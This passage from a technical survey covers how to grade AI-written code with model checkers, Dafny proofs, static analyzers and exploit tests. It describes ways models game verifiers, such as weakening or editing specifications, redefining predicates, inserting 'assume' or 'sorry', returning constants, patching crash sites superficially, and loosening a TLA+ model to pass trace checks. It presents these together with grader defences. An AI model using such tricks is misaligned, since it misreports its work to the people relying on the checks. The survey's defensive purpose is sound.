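With `n` in the billions, unrolling would take too long. ESBMC can instead use k-induction, which checks the first k passes as before, then tries to show that whenever k passes in a row satisfy the property, the next one does too. The index in this loop is a remainder after division by 3, so it is 0, 1 or 2 for any `i`, and the proof covers every `n`.

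### Visiting every state of a model

Some bugs depend on timing instead of input. Suppose two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, each add 1 to a shared counter that starts at 0. Each thread reads the counter and then writes back the value it read plus 1. The counter should end at 2.

TLA+ is a language for describing such systems, and TLC is a model checker for it. A TLA+ specification has a model and invariants (Cheng, Su and colleagues, *Specula*, 2026). The model lists the variables, their starting values and the possible steps, and an invariant is a property that must hold in every reachable state. Here the invariant would be "if both threads have finished, the counter is 2".

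TLC explores states one by one instead of building one large formula. It starts from the initial state, applies every possible step, stores each new state, and repeats until no new states appear. If a state records the counter, each thread's progress and the value each thread has read, this model has 13 reachable states. Both threads have finished in three of them, and the counter is 1 in one of those three. TLC normally explores the shortest runs first, so it reports a shortest route to the bad state: the first thread reads 0, the second reads 0, the first writes 1 and the second writes 1.

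The two threads can interleave their four steps in only 6 ways, but ten threads with two steps each can interleave theirs in more than two quadrillion. TLC merges runs that reach the same state, yet the number of states still grows so fast that people have to keep models small. Cheng and colleagues' system, Specula, uses AI agents to write TLA+ models of existing software and then checks them with TLC. In one of these models, computers never crash and clients send at most two read requests, so if TLC finds no errors, that result holds only under those restrictions.

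Model checkers can find many bugs even with small limits. TLC exposed 200 of the 249 bugs that Cheng and colleagues found in 48 systems. For 187 of the 200, it found the shortest possible counterexample, with a median length of 9 steps, and long random runs found the other 13. This count would mostly miss bugs that need much longer runs to appear.

### Five verdicts

A checker's result belongs in one of five categories, and a grader should store it that way.

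| Verdict | What the experimenter may conclude |
|---|---|
| Violation | Some run breaks the property, if the checker modelled the program correctly |
| No violation within the bound | No run up to the chosen length breaks the property |
| Proved | No run of any length breaks the property |
| Timeout | Nothing in either direction |
| Tool error | Nothing about the code |

In the larger FormAI study, ESBMC found a violation in 62.07% of 310,531 programs and proved 8.27% free of the faults it checks for. It ran out of time on 26.99% and failed with an error on 2.67%. The share of programs with a violation is therefore between 62% and 92%. Among the decided programs it is 88%, but the undecided ones probably differ from them, since long programs take longer to check.

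The undecided programs also affect the ranking of the models:

| Model | Violation | Proved | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 51.3% | 12.4% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.1% | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 67.0% | 11.6% | 16.3% |

GPT-4o-mini would rank third among the nine models if timeouts counted as passes, but last if only proofs did. Gemma 7B would rank third if only proofs counted, although it had the most violations. GPT-4o-mini wrote the longest programs, averaging 104 lines against Gemma's 67, and had the fewest violations per line.

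Tool errors can completely distort a result. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), directory conflicts and missing modules prevented any specification from passing the TLC model checker under three of the four prompting methods.

### From 51% to 62% vulnerable

The two FormAI studies are the largest applications of model checking to generated code in this literature. In the first, Tihanyi and colleagues labelled 51.24% of GPT-3.5's 112,000 programs vulnerable. In the second, which covered 331,000 programs from nine models, the share was 62.07%. The method also changed between the studies, so the increase does not mean that newer models write worse code.

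The first study used k = 1 and a limit of 30 seconds, so ESBMC followed each loop for only one pass. It would have found no error in the four-entry loop. The study also combined successful checks and timeouts into one total of 48,749 programs. Its 57,389 vulnerable programs were 51.24% of the whole collection but 54% of the 106,139 that ESBMC processed.

The second study ran ESBMC with k-induction and no fixed limit on loop unrolling, for up to 500 seconds. It found a violation in 65.07% of GPT-3.5's programs, about 14 points more than the first study, and in 62.07% of programs across all nine models. The comparison with the first study is imperfect because the second also removed near-duplicates, used a newer version of ESBMC and added a check for memory leaks.

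Tihanyi and colleagues checked the same 1,000 programs repeatedly under different settings. With k = 1, ESBMC found violations in 428 of them, even with 1,000 seconds per program. With unlimited unrolling and k-induction, it found violations in 491 after 300 seconds and in 519 with the final settings. The change of method therefore raised the share of programs with detected violations by about nine percentage points.

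With a 1,000-second limit, raising k from 2 to 3 reduced the number of faulty programs exposed from 407 to 390, because more of the checks ran out of time.

The 1,000 programs are useful only for comparing settings. ESBMC found 416 of them (42%) clean, compared with 8% of the full collection. That gap is too large to be due to chance in a random sample, so either the sample was unrepresentative or the procedure changed.

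### When adding two numbers counts as a vulnerability

Under FormAI's rules, the sum program counts as vulnerable because its addition can overflow. Whether anyone could exploit the overflow depends on who enters the numbers and how the result is used. If someone at home gets a wrong total for numbers above two billion, the program has a bug, but an attacker can't exploit it. If a server used the same addition to decide how much memory to reserve, an attacker might be able to make it reserve too little.

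The two reports of a buffer overflow at `scanf` are harder to defend. A call that reads an integer stores it in space reserved for one integer, so typing too many digits gives a wrong value but does not write past the end. A program can overflow a buffer when it reads text of any length into a fixed-size array. FormAI counts both cases as "buffer overflow on scanf", a category that makes up 28% of the 765,366 violations in the second study.

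ESBMC does not check for some classes of security holes, such as SQL injection and weak encryption, and a program that does almost nothing passes easily. The 62% is best described as the share of programs in which ESBMC found at least one violation of its safety rules within 500 seconds. It is not comparable with the rates in the human-written collections that Tihanyi and colleagues list, because those collections take their labels from patches, static analyzers or manual review.

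The checker can be wrong. The first FormAI paper treats every reported violation as certain. While preparing the second paper, Tihanyi and colleagues found and reported seventeen bugs in ESBMC, and its developers had fixed thirteen of them by publication. Some affected the overflow checks and others the k-induction rule, so both reported violations and proofs could be wrong. They also found bugs in CBMC, another model checker for C.

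An experimenter can guard against false violations by running the program on the inputs from the counterexample. A proof provides no such inputs, but a second checker can examine the same program. CBMC is not ideal for checking ESBMC's results because, according to Dantas and colleagues, the two tools began from the same software, although ESBMC's developers have since replaced most of it.

### What a proof covers

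A program verifier needs no bound, because whoever writes the program also supplies a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. This is `largest` in Dafny:

```dafny
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (best: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] <= best
  ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < a.Length && a[i] == best
{
  best := a[0];
  var n := 1;
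  while n < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= n <= a.Length
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < n ==> a[i] <= best
    invariant exists i :: 0 <= i < n && a[i] == best
  {
    if a[n] > best { best := a[n]; }
    n := n + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a condition on the input, and the `ensures` lines are conditions on the result: no number in the list exceeds `best`, and `best` is in the list. Dafny uses a solver to check that the invariants hold before the loop starts, that each pass preserves them, and that they imply the `ensures` conditions when the loop ends. If a model's code starts `best` at 0 or −1,000, the last invariant fails the first of these checks, because the list may not contain that number.

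Dafny also rejects correct programs. If the model leaves out the last invariant, the code computes the same result, but Dafny can no longer prove that `best` is in the list. Bursuc and colleagues observed that models write the code easily but struggle with the proof, so a verifier's failure rate doesn't measure how often the code is wrong. The verdict can also vary between attempts. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of real software issues with machine-checked proofs, flags 23 cases as flaky because they needed more than one attempt.

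A successful proof covers every list that meets the `requires` line. It assumes that Dafny and its solver have no relevant bugs and that the compiler translates the program faithfully. It also depends on how the verifier represents numbers. *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) translates Rust programs into Lean, usually replacing fixed-size signed integers with unlimited ones and decimal arithmetic with exact arithmetic. The sum program could be proved correct under that translation even though the Rust version can overflow. Li and Wang accept this to keep the proofs manageable, and describe the results as proofs about idealised computations.

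A proof doesn't cover speed or memory unless the specification mentions them. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) translated 250 programming contest problems into Dafny and had an agent write verified solutions. They then compiled the verified easy and medium solutions to Python and ran the contest's own tests. Of 127 solutions, 38 passed, 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory. None failed by giving a wrong answer. Some of the slowness comes from the translation to Python, but the specifications also gave the agent no reason to avoid slow methods that were easier to prove.

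### How often models succeed

Bursuc and colleagues use the word "vericoding" for writing code together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. Their 2025 benchmark has 12,504 specifications, of which 3,029 are in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Some came from earlier verification benchmarks, others from ordinary programming tasks and the documentation of mathematical libraries. Language models translated many of them from one language to another. After quality checks, 10,868 remained.

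The model receives the specification with gaps where the code and proof should go. A script searches its answer for known ways of cheating, the verifier checks the completed file, and the model gets any error messages back. The model normally has five attempts. In a test on one set of tasks, adding a description of the task in words did not significantly improve the results.

The benchmark's headline rates of 82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for Lean are the shares of tasks that at least one of nine models solved. The best single model solved fewer tasks in each language. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in Dafny with 67.5%, and GPT-5 did best in Verus and Lean with 30.9% and 17.9%. The Lean figures exclude 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, of which the nine models together solved 41.8%.

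The three languages had different sets of tasks, so the gaps between their success rates may partly reflect easier specifications. In *AlgoVeri*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote matching specifications in all three languages for 77 textbook algorithms. The order of the languages stayed the same, but the success rates were lower. The researchers also had a language model check whether each verified program used the algorithm the task asked for. For example, bubble sort and merge sort both satisfy a specification of sorting, but bubble sort is far slower on long lists.

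| Benchmark and model | Model writes | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding, best single model | Code and proof | 68% | 31% | 18% |
| Vericoding, any of nine models | Code and proof | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| AlgoVeri, Gemini 3 Flash, verified | Code and proof | 56% | 26% | 9% |
| AlgoVeri, Gemini 3 Flash, verified and as requested | Code and proof | 40% | 25% | 8% |
| AxDafny agent on contest problems | Code and proof | 56% | – | – |
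| AutoSpec, Claude Opus 5.5 | Proof only | – | – | 73% |

AutoSpec (November 2026) tested models on 159 existing Rust programs, which they only had to prove correct. Claude Opus 5.5, using Lean interactively for up to 100 tool calls, proved 89% of the smaller programs and half of the larger ones. With the same tools and limit, Claude Opus 4.5 proved 3.8% of all the programs, and the second-best model, GPT-6 Sol, proved 18.9%. Success rates for Lean from 2025 are out of date, though some of the difference comes from AutoSpec's easier task.

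Repeated attempts also matter a great deal. On the contest problems, GPT-5.5 verified 11.6% with one attempt, while the AxDafny agent verified 56.4% with up to twenty attempts.

### Specifications that let wrong programs through

All these rates count proofs of whatever the specification states. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, gives an example of a specification that is too weak, from a contest problem about packing cowbells. The only promise was that the answer is not negative, so a constant satisfies it:

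```dafny
ensures result >= 0
{ result := 0; }
```

A specification can also give the answer away. In a problem about the area of a farm, the promise used a helper function that already computed the area, and the model only had to call it:

```dafny
ensures result == RemainingFarmArea(a, b)
{ result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b); }
```

The result is correct here, but the experimenter learns nothing about whether the model could have worked out the formula.

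Contradictions can cause either kind of error. No number meets both of these input conditions, so every program verifies, whatever it does:

```dafny
requires n > 10
requires n < 5
```

If the promises contradict each other, no program that finishes can verify, and the grader rejects every solution:

```dafny
ensures r > 0
ensures r < 0
```

Finally, a model that can edit the specification may replace it with one that is trivial to prove:

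```dafny
ensures sorted(a)   // in the task
ensures true        // in the model's answer
```

Adding `requires a.Length == 0` has nearly the same effect, since an empty list is always sorted. *TLA+-Bench* (2026) notes that a model checker, too, can pass a specification that asserts nothing, a problem known as vacuity.

Weak specifications are common enough to change results. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful answers and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had badly translated specifications. Tan used reinforcement learning to train a small model on Dafny tasks from the same benchmark, giving a score of 1 for a verified program and 0.1 for one that only compiled. The average score on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, but many of the answers Tan read were short bodies that returned a constant or called a helper function.

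Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks and kept 1,149 that seemed faithful to their descriptions, did not reveal too much and were not trivial. In training on these tasks, the score peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. These tasks were also harder, so the drop from the first score doesn't measure exactly how much of that score came from weak specifications.

### Defences

To stop a model from altering the specification, the grader can keep its own copy and insert only the model's code and proof. Bursuc and colleagues did this. They foresaw that a model could comment out the specification by opening a comment in one inserted section and closing it in the next, but no model tried it.

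If the model returns a whole file, the grader has to compare its specifications with the originals. Checking only that every original line is still present would let the model add `requires a.Length == 0`. The grader also has to protect the definitions, because the model could satisfy `ensures sorted(a)` by redefining `sorted` as always true. Breen and colleagues forbid any change to the supplied specifications and definitions. For Lean, Li and Wang used Lean Comparator, a tool that rejects a proof if it changes the theorem or relies on non-standard axioms.

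Verification languages also have commands that skip part of the proof. Dafny accepts `assume` to take a fact for granted and `{:verify false}` to skip a check, and Lean accepts `sorry` in place of a missing proof. These are useful in unfinished work, but a grader must reject them in a final answer. Generated code can also call an answer hidden in the specification. Benchmark designers can prevent this by declaring the specification's helper functions "ghost", which means they exist only for the proof and cannot run. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) instead searches the generated code for direct calls to the specification's own predicate and excludes those cases from its main result.

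Ordinary tests are still useful alongside a proof. For example, a program that always returns 0 satisfies the cowbell specification but fails almost any test of the real task. As in ordinary grading, the tests must stay hidden. Encouragingly, no verified contest solution in the AxDafny study gave a wrong answer, although most hit a time or memory limit before completing all the tests.

Making small changes to a program can show whether its specification is strong enough. *MutDafny* (2025) does this to verified Dafny programs and looks for mutants that still verify, since these may reveal behaviour the specification leaves open. *SWE-Proof* adds a check with real bugs. It required all 1,709 of its pre-repair versions of code to fail the specification that the reference solution passes, and all did.

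A surviving mutant may be equivalent to the original, so its survival doesn't prove that the specification is weak. A verifier can also reject a mutant when the specification is useless. If the only postcondition of `Largest` were `ensures true`, a mutant that starts `best` at 0 would still fail, because it breaks the invariants in the body. Rejection is evidence of a strong specification only if the mutant violates a postcondition, which the grader can test by running the mutant and checking the postconditions on its output.

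For some of their hardest tasks, Zhao and colleagues proved that each clause of the specification was free of internal contradictions, and showed that dropping any clause would allow unwanted behaviour. Checking clauses one by one would miss the conflict between `r > 0` and `r < 0`, because each can hold on its own. A verified reference solution rules out contradictory postconditions, and one example input that meets all the `requires` lines rules out contradictory preconditions.

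### Checking that a model matches the code

TLC checks a TLA+ model, which may differ from the program it describes. Suppose a programmer has made a shared counter's read and write a single uninterruptible step, but the model still has two steps. TLC then reports a lost update that the program cannot produce, and a grader would reject correct code. If the model has one step and the program has two, TLC misses the lost update and the grader accepts incorrect code.

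Trace checking looks for such mismatches by comparing the model with recordings of the real program. In Specula, described by Cheng and colleagues, an agent adds recording commands to the code so that each run produces a trace, a list of events with the values of the important variables. Another TLA+ specification makes the model replay the trace, and TLC checks, one event at a time, that the model can take the same step and reach the same values. If the model can't, it differs from the code at or before that event.

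For the counter, a trace in which both threads read 0 before either writes would reveal the mismatch, because the one-step model doesn't allow it. The test only works if a recorded run contains that order of events, because runs in which the threads never overlap fit both models, however many are recorded.

A model that allows too much also passes trace checking. If the model let the counter change to any value at any time, it could replay every trace. This problem arises in practice when AI agents repair a model that failed trace checking. In one case, an agent working on a model of Kudu, a database system, made a trace fit by letting a server overwrite the end of its log unconditionally. The repaired model passed trace checking, but it allowed a delayed message to delete committed entries. Specula caught this because it also runs TLC on each repaired model, checking the invariant that servers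 agree on committed entries.

Even then, a violation may come from a wrong model or a wrong invariant, so Specula tries to reproduce it in the real program. It reproduced 98% of the violations it classified as real bugs. Cheng and colleagues reported 89 bugs to developers, who had confirmed 68 by the time the study appeared.

Trace checking matters when grading TLA+ specifications, because a specification can be valid and still describe the wrong system. *SysMoBench* (2025) uses trace checking, among other tests, to grade AI-written formal models of real software, such as the distributed database etcd. *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026), which uses the same tasks, reports SysMoBench's finding that language models fail mainly at matching the system's behaviour, not at syntax.

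The full procedure takes too long for some experiments. Specula took between 1.4 and 9.9 hours per system, which is reasonable for a database but not for 100,000 short programs.

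## Grading security with static analyzers and exploit tests

Researchers who grade generated code mostly use static analyzers to find security holes that ESBMC doesn't look for, such as SQL injection or a missing password check. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) reviewed nine 2025 studies of secure code generation, eight of which used a static analyzer.

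### How an analyzer reaches a verdict

This Python function looks up a user by name:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query)
```

If somebody enters `' OR '1'='1` as a name, the condition becomes true for every row and the function returns all the users. This attack is an SQL injection. A safe version sends the name separately, so the database treats it as a plain value:

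```python
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

Some analyzers look for patterns in code. Bandit parses a Python file into a tree and runs small checks on it, while Semgrep compares code with rules that follow the syntax of the language (Lunghi, Djire et al., 2026, *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*). A rule for SQL injection could flag any call to `execute` whose query is built by joining strings.

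CodeQL can also trace data from one function to the next, using a database it builds from the program. A tracing rule lists sources of untrusted data (such as a web form), dangerous calls (such as `execute`), and functions that make data safe. CodeQL reports any path that leads from a source to a dangerous call without passing through one of those functions.

Pattern rules and CodeQL both raise false alarms. The pattern rule flags a program that builds a query using a table name from a fixed list of two, although no attacker can influence the name. In a C example from *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), CodeQL warned of an overflow where a program writes a number between 0 and 1, with two decimals, into a 100-character buffer.

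Analyzers also miss weaknesses. In `find_user`, the name is only a parameter, so if the grader analyzes this function alone, a tracing rule may have no path from a web form to report. Sun and colleagues found that CodeQL missed a program that used newly requested memory without checking that the request had succeeded. Firouzi and Ghafari describe code meant to allow redirects only to example.com that could still accept `https://example.com@evil.com`, which leads to evil.com. Neither CodeQL nor Semgrep flagged it. Rules are weakest on missing permission checks, because a general rule does not specify who should be allowed to do what.

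### Running the attack

A grader can instead run the program and attack it. For `find_user`, it would create a database with two users, submit `' OR '1'='1`, and check whether both users' records come back. BaxBench, a set of web-server tasks that Lunghi and colleagues used, starts each application in a container, runs functional tests, then attacks the running server. An application counts as insecure if at least one attack succeeds.

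A successful attack is strong evidence that a program is vulnerable if it obtains something a correct program would never give away. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the program is secure, because the program may block only that exact attack or may not start at all. For example, a program that rejects names containing "OR" blocks an SQL injection that uses "OR" but not the same one in lower case.

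A Semgrep rule that conflicted with the task requirements distorted an experiment by Lunghi and colleagues. They ran Semgrep while DeepSeek-V4.1-flash was writing code for BaxBench, and put each alert into the prompt before the model continued. The share of applications that an attack broke into fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%. The share that both worked and withstood the attacks fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. The tasks require the server to listen on all network addresses so that the tests can reach it, but the Semgrep rule warns against this, and following it made the servers unreachable.

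Attacks also take more work to prepare, because someone has to write them for each task, while an analyzer can scan code nobody has seen before.

### How accurate the analyzers are

Published results conflict, even for the same tool. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, ran three analyzers on one model's answers to 1,140 Python tasks. CodeQL flagged about 14 programs, for a security score (the share of programs without an alert) of 0.9877. Bandit flagged 287 (0.7482) and Bearer 395 (0.6535).

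Dai and colleagues labelled 42 programs from another model by hand and found 21 vulnerable. CodeQL had flagged 2 of the 21, Bandit 3 and Bearer 9. Sun and colleagues inspected 40 programs by hand and also found 21 vulnerable. CodeQL had flagged 19 of these 21, and its verdict was correct for 37 of the 40 programs.

Sampling explains part of the gap. Sun and colleagues chose their 40 programs so that half had alerts and half did not, which ensured that the sample included many vulnerable programs CodeQL had caught. Two of the 20 programs without alerts were vulnerable, which gives a rough estimate that a tenth of all unflagged programs are vulnerable. At that rate, CodeQL catches about 80% of vulnerable programs if it flags 30% of the output, but only about half if it flags 10%.

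The choice of rules probably explains more. Sun and colleagues gave the models short prompts that each invited one known weakness, then ran CodeQL queries for that weakness. Of the 41 queries, 12 were written for these scenarios, and earlier researchers had inspected the set by hand and had two errors fixed. Dai and colleagues labelled 42 programs, written for tasks that also came with notes on likely weaknesses, but the scan used CodeQL's existing rules, which they point out do not cover every kind of weakness. Many of their programs were also isolated functions like `find_user`, and rules that trace data are poorly suited to these.

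In the largest manual check, Firouzi and Ghafari had reviewers label 1,080 Python samples that GPT-4o had written for 108 tasks, each designed around one weakness. The reviewers found 39% of the samples vulnerable. CodeQL flagged 34% of the vulnerable samples (its recall), and 67% of the samples it flagged were vulnerable (its precision). Semgrep had a recall of 54% and a precision of 52%.

Semgrep passed 60% of the samples as secure, and the reviewers passed 61%. But its precision and recall imply that it passed about 190 vulnerable samples and flagged about 210 secure ones, errors that nearly cancelled out in the total. Firouzi and Ghafari report that 65% of its verdicts were right, compared with 61% for a grader that called every sample secure. Some of the false alarms may be real flaws, because the reviewers labelled only the weakness that each task was designed around.

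### Flags and the base rate

Precision is hard to interpret without the base rate, the share of all programs that are insecure. If 40% of programs are insecure, a tool that flags programs at random has a precision of about 40%. Precision divided by the base rate is how many times more likely a flagged program is to be insecure than a program picked at random, so a result of 1 means the tool's alerts are no better than random flagging.

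| Study and code | Analyzer | Insecure | Precision | Recall | Precision ÷ base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firouzi and Ghafari, GPT-4o | CodeQL | 39% | 67% | 34% | 1.7 |
| Firouzi and Ghafari, GPT-4o | Semgrep | 39% | 52% | 54% | 1.3 |
| Lunghi and colleagues, DeepSeek on BaxBench | Semgrep or Bandit | 41.0% | 38.6% | 32.4% | 0.9 |
| Lunghi and colleagues, DeepSeek on SecEvalPlus | Semgrep or Bandit | 62.0% | 75.0% | 4.2% | 1.2 |
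| Lunghi and colleagues, DeepSeek on RiskyPy | Semgrep or Bandit | 45.5% | 47.6% | 93.8% | 1.0 |

The last three rows, from November 2026, include only programs that worked. On BaxBench, the analyzers flagged 32.4% of the exploitable applications, and flagged applications were slightly less likely to be exploitable than the average application. This is plausible because the most frequent alert was about the network address that the task required.

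Many of the weaknesses in SecEvalPlus have no recognisable pattern in the code, so the static analyzers flagged little, although most of the programs failed a security test.

The analyzers' 93.8% recall on RiskyPy is weak evidence that they can tell vulnerable programs from secure ones, because the benchmark's designers kept a task only if Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a model's solution to it, and the analyzers flagged 89.6% of the working programs, secure or not. RiskyPy's labels are also less certain than those of the other two benchmarks because they come from a language model, and two experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed on only 33.

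### Programs that do nothing

A static analyzer finds no weaknesses in an empty function. Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-Coder for code that creates files with random numbers in them. The program worked, but an attacker could have made it write outside the intended folder. When they tried again with CodeGuard+, a method that steers the model towards secure code as it writes, the model produced only the import lines and the function's header, so the code would pass any security scan.

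Dai and colleagues looked at 183 cases in which DeepSeek-Coder's original program worked but triggered a static analyzer alert. In each case, one of four security methods had produced a version that triggered no alert but no longer worked. In 143 of these cases, the method had removed code.

Many earlier studies could not detect this because they measured security on one set of tasks and function on another. Running both checks on the same program and counting it only if it passes both solves the problem. When the model gets one attempt, this measure is called Secure-Pass@1. With PromSec, a method that rewrites the prompt, the share of GPT-3.5's programs without a Bandit alert rose from 75% to 85%, but Secure-Pass@1 fell from 32% to 24%. Dai and colleagues also propose a score that gives partial credit. A program without alerts earns (eᵖ − 1)/(e − 1) points, where p is the share of tests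 it passes, so passing half the tests earns 0.38.

Also testing whether the code works doesn't help if the model has learned to avoid the analyzer's alerts. When Lunghi and colleagues put Semgrep's alerts into DeepSeek's prompts on RiskyPy, the share of programs that worked and had no alert rose from 10.0% to 57.1%, but the share that worked and that the independent judge considered safe rose only from 52.5% to 64.4%. Across all models and methods that used an analyzer, the first measure improved significantly in all 12 comparisons and the second in only 2.

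### Patches that stop the crash and leave the bug

Language models also repair security holes, and graders often test these patches by rerunning the original exploit. A patch can pass by blocking that one input without fixing the hole.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into an array, and the part of mruby that runs the program relies on this. One comparison in the compiler used the wrong number, so in some calls 15 arguments arrived unpacked. The program then read an ordinary value as the address of an array and crashed. The developers corrected the number. An AI agent instead added a check where the crash occurred. This stopped the exploit, but the compiler still made the same mistake, similar calls elsewhere still crashed, and some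 inputs could now produce wrong results without any error.

PatchBench therefore tests more than the original exploit. It makes many small changes to the exploit's input and keeps the variants that also crash the program. It also runs the project's own tests and a set of harmless inputs, on which the patched program must give the same output as a correctly repaired one. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original exploit on 97.2% of 213 tasks and all the variants on 81.7%, but passed every check on only 59.2%. Across 11 agents, testing only the original exploit inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average. The factor would probably be smaller for ordinary bugs, because Shen and colleagues chose only bugs whose cause lies outside the functions listed in the crash report.

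A partial fix can also pass a crash test. *RootSink* (2026) examines a vulnerability in pjsip, a communications library, that the library's developers fixed by changing eight separate blocks of code. Applying only one of these changes stops the crash.

A patch can stop a crash but break something else. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, October 2026) describes a bug in PHP's `range` function, which crashed on `range(9.9, [])` because it treated the empty list as text. One possible patch adds a check where the crash occurred and returns an error unless both values are text. This stops the crash and passes PHP's older tests, but it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is meant to accept. Only the test the maintainers added with their own fix detects this.

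Le and colleagues ran exploit tests on 112 real bugs. Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the crash in 90.2% of cases but passed the maintainers' new tests in only 60.7%. The older tests did little to catch bad patches, since 94.6% of the model's patches passed them. Some of the patches that failed the new tests may have been correct.

Showing the exploit to the model widens the gap between the share of patches that stop the exploit and the share that pass the maintainers' tests. On 62 bugs in the Go language, giving Claude Sonnet 4.0 the exploit's source code raised the first share from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the second only from 41.9% to 48.4%.

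A dispute over patches for complex vulnerabilities comes partly from two different measures of success. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) counts a patch as successful only if it closes every known route of attack without wrongly changing the program's behaviour. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* reports that 26.0% of the patches succeeded, and that a later review found 86% had blocked the supplied exploit. Both figures can be correct, but neither cleanly measures the models' ability, because the review found that some prompts had told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbidden them to test. The 26.0% also relies on grades from the two models that wrote the patches.

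### Choosing and combining the tools

An experimenter who has to grade security can proceed in this order:

1. Decide which weaknesses count and what an attacker controls. Dai and colleagues list as a CodeQL miss a program that runs a shell script supplied by its user. The task had asked for exactly that, so whether it is a hole depends on who supplies the script.
2. Choose a check for each weakness. Attacks suit anything that a request can trigger, including missing permission checks, since the grader can log in as one user and ask for another's data. A model checker suits memory errors in C. An analyzer suits weaknesses that are plain in the code but hard to attack in a short test, such as outdated encryption or a password in the source.
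3. Try every analyzer rule on a vulnerable and a safe solution to the same task. Remove rules that flag the safe one or contradict the task.
4. Run the functional tests on the same programs, and count a success only when a program works and passes the security checks. Keep every request in the denominator.
5. Hide the attacks from the model and add variants. Do not score with an analyzer whose alerts the model has seen.
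6. Report successful attacks separately from alerts, which are weaker evidence, and have people check a sample of both flagged and unflagged programs.

An experimenter using two analyzers must also decide whether one alert is enough. Firouzi and Ghafari found that only 30% of the vulnerable samples were flagged by both CodeQL and Semgrep, but 76% of the samples that both flagged were vulnerable. Based on their figures, counting an alert from either tool would have caught only about 58% of the vulnerable samples, and half of the flagged samples would have been secure. Requiring both alerts makes sense when each false alarm takes up a person's time. Accepting either is better when missing a vulnerability is the greater danger.

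## Separating faults of the grading system from faults of the code

All the checkers described so far run inside a grading harness, and a broken harness can give correct code a score of zero. If this happens throughout an experiment, the low scores can be mistaken for a finding about the models.

### No passes in 650 attempts

*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* tested how well 25 open-weight models turn English descriptions into TLA+. Each model received 26 descriptions under four prompting methods, for 2,600 runs in total. Few-shot prompting shows the model three finished examples, and progressive prompting adds guidance on each part of a specification. Half completion supplies the first half of the real specification and asks for the second, and fill-in-the-middle supplies the beginning and end and asks for the missing middle 40%.

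SANY, the TLA+ parser, checked each specification, and those that parsed went on to the TLC model checker.

| Prompting method | Runs | Parsed by SANY | Passed TLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | 650 | 173 | 0 |
| Progressive | 650 | 162 | 56 |
| Half completion | 650 | 80 | 0 |
| Fill-in-the-middle | 650 | 92 | 0 |

The researchers concluded that only progressive prompting produces specifications that are correct in meaning. But a note under their results attributes the three zeros to directory conflicts and missing modules. TLC normally names the directory for its working files after the start time, so runs that start almost together can try to use the same directory. This error has nothing to do with the specification. A missing-module error means that TLC could not find another file that the specification builds on. It usually comes from the harness, although a model could also cause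 it by inventing a module.

In one of the 650 fill-in-the-middle runs, DeepSeek r1:70b reproduced the missing part of the reference specification exactly, but the completed specification still did not pass.

### Which conclusions survive

The study's counts, which are meant to separate harness failures from model failures, do not add up. It attributes 97.2% of the few-shot failures to infrastructure, but that share includes the 477 specifications that SANY had already rejected. For half completion, it lists 159 missing-module errors, although only 80 specifications had parsed and should have reached TLC.

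These numbers are too inconsistent for a corrected pass rate, but they allow a rough range. Of the 173 few-shot specifications that parsed, 18 failed because of an invalid configuration file, which the researchers attribute to the models. The other 155 might have passed, so the true few-shot rate is between 0 and 24%. Progressive prompting's 8.6% is within that range. If the few-shot specifications that parsed had passed TLC as often as the progressive ones that parsed, few-shot prompting would have scored about 9%.

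The study also contains direct evidence against its conclusion. In a separate experiment, five commercial models received only few-shot prompts, and 15 of their 130 specifications passed TLC. GPT-5 did best, with 7 of 26.

Even some of the configuration errors may not be the models' fault. A TLC configuration file lists the invariants to check by name. The researchers describe this file as part of their dataset in one place and as part of the model's output in another. If the harness used the dataset's file, a correct specification that named an invariant differently would fail, much as a correct pylint repair would fail without `get_annotation`.

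The parsing results do not depend on TLC, so they remain valid. Even with the best method, only 26.6% of the open-weight models' specifications parsed. The rest often failed because the models used mathematical symbols or semicolons that TLA+ does not accept. The parsing results only partly support the claim that DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model beat its 70-billion-parameter model with every method. The smaller model produced far more specifications that parsed with few-shot prompting (22 to 0) and progressive prompting (15 to 3), but fewer with half completion (1 to 3) and the same number with fill-in-the-middle.

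All 30 models date from 2025 or earlier, so even the sound results describe only older models. The commercial models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Why an infrastructure error needs its own label

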